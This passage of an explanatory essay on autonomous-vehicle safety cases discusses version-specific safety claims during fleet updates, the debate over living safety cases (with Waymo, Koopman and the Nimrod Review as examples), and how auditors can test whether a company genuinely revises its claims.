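
### Matching the safety case to each software version

The feature behind the school-bus violations had caused no such problem until another part of the software changed. Evidence that vehicles running the July version stay stopped for school buses no longer applied in September, although nobody had changed that feature. For each release, a company therefore has to identify which claims depend directly or indirectly on the changed parts, and either repeat the tests for those claims or record why the old results still hold.

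A single safety case labelled "current" also can't describe a fleet in the middle of an update. Suppose the fictional company has updated 200 vehicles so far, and its tests of the new version went well:

| Vehicles | Cameras | Software | D1 | Permitted operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Revision B | New | Mitigated | Normal |
| 230 | Revision B | Old | Open | 30 km/h near known striped surfaces |
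| 70 | Revision A | Old | Open; new version not yet tested on these cameras | As above, and no new version until the tests are done |

If a manager marked D1 as mitigated when the rollout began, the safety case would be wrong for 300 vehicles. The dispatch system should read the permitted operation from this record, so that it can't send a vehicle running the old version on a trip permitted only for the new one. Waymo faced the same difficulty in its June rollout, because it began to resume freeway trips four days before the last vehicle had the update.

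The record has to cover maps and the instructions for remote assistants as well as software, because a difference in any of them can change a vehicle's safety case. Waymo's flood remedy, for example, consisted of weather controls and map changes, so two vehicles with identical software could have had different safety cases if one still had the old map.

If the new release brakes too often, the company may want to reinstall an earlier version. That version's safety case predates *Illusion of Depth*, so the company would have to add every defeater it has recorded since that case was written and bring back the restrictions that applied.

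### The dispute over living safety cases

Supporters of living safety cases argue that no company can foresee everything its vehicles will meet. Koopman has long held that surprises will continue after deployment and that companies need a reliable way to feed them back into the safety case. In Wagner and Carlan's framework, which draws on his work, a violated claim should start a repair process, and the company may have to ground the fleet while engineers find the cause. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023), Waymo treats safety partly as confidence that keeps growing and assumes that every system can be improved.

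The school-bus case partly supports them. Waymo's monitoring detected an event within about a week of the broad deployment, and its engineers found the cause within weeks. Waymo could not have used that finding in a safety case that nobody planned to revise.

Critics answer that companies can use the promise to revise a safety case later as an excuse to deploy too early. If a company responds to every gap by promising to monitor it and send an update, other road users bear the risk while the company learns. Wagner and Carlan also warn companies against setting low initial quality goals on the assumption that later updates will fix the bugs. An assessor can test for this problem by deleting every promise of future work from the safety case. If the top claim no longer follows from what remains, the vehicles aren't ready.

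A good record of repairs could still count in a company's favour, but only if the repairs work. Koopman counts two failed fixes for the school-bus problem and asks how anyone can be confident the next time a company says a fault is fixed. He also asks whether people outside the company should help decide when to take vehicles out of service. An outside role would slow some decisions and might bring in local politics. However, Austin's request was narrow and concerned children, and the company that refused it would have lost revenue by agreeing.

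Critics also say that safety cases turn into paperwork. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod Review, a public inquiry led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, reported in 2009 that the safety case had missed the dangers that destroyed the aircraft. Those who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. The contractor had left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified, and the independent adviser approved the work without reading the reports.

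A robotaxi fleet's long record without attacks invites the same assumption. Revising the safety case often does not by itself protect against this, and might make things worse if reviewers get a new version every two weeks and approve it without reading it. The Nimrod Review recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, having the operators write them, and calling them "risk cases" to keep attention on what could go wrong.

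Waymo's reply to a related criticism is less convincing. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias because their authors look for evidence that the system is safe. Favarò and colleagues hope that publishing their approach will counter the belief that safety cases include only favourable information. But they describe their publication as a methods paper rather than a results paper, and it doesn't include the safety case, so readers can judge whether the method is sensible but can't check whether unfavourable evidence has ever changed a claim.

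### What an auditor can check

An auditor with access to the company's records can check how often attack papers lead it to withdraw or narrow a claim. In three years, the fictional company fully analyses 18 such papers. If each had a one-in-five chance of forcing a claim to be withdrawn or narrowed, the chance that none did would be 0.8^18, or about 2 per cent. A record with no such changes is more likely to mean that the analysts look for reasons to close defeaters than that the vehicles are exceptionally robust. The auditor should also read the claims that the company withdrew, because it could withdraw a few trivial ones to appear rigorous.

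The age of open defeaters shows whether anyone enforces the deadlines. A company can improve its averages by closing many minor defeaters quickly, so the auditor should ask for the oldest serious one and for every deadline the company has extended. A company can also make an old defeater look new by closing it and reopening it under a new number. Sorting the records by claim and by source paper will reveal this.

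The person who closes a defeater should not be the engineer who designed the fix or a manager whose bonus depends on fleet size. Formal independence isn't enough, as the Nimrod adviser showed. The auditor can pick a few closed defeaters at random and ask whoever signed them to explain, without notes, why each attack fails. The auditor can also ask when that person last refused to sign.

An auditor can choose ten vehicles at the depot and ask for the safety case that applies to each one's cameras, software, map and current restrictions. If the staff need a week to find out which software version a vehicle is running, they could not have known whether it was safe to send out that morning.
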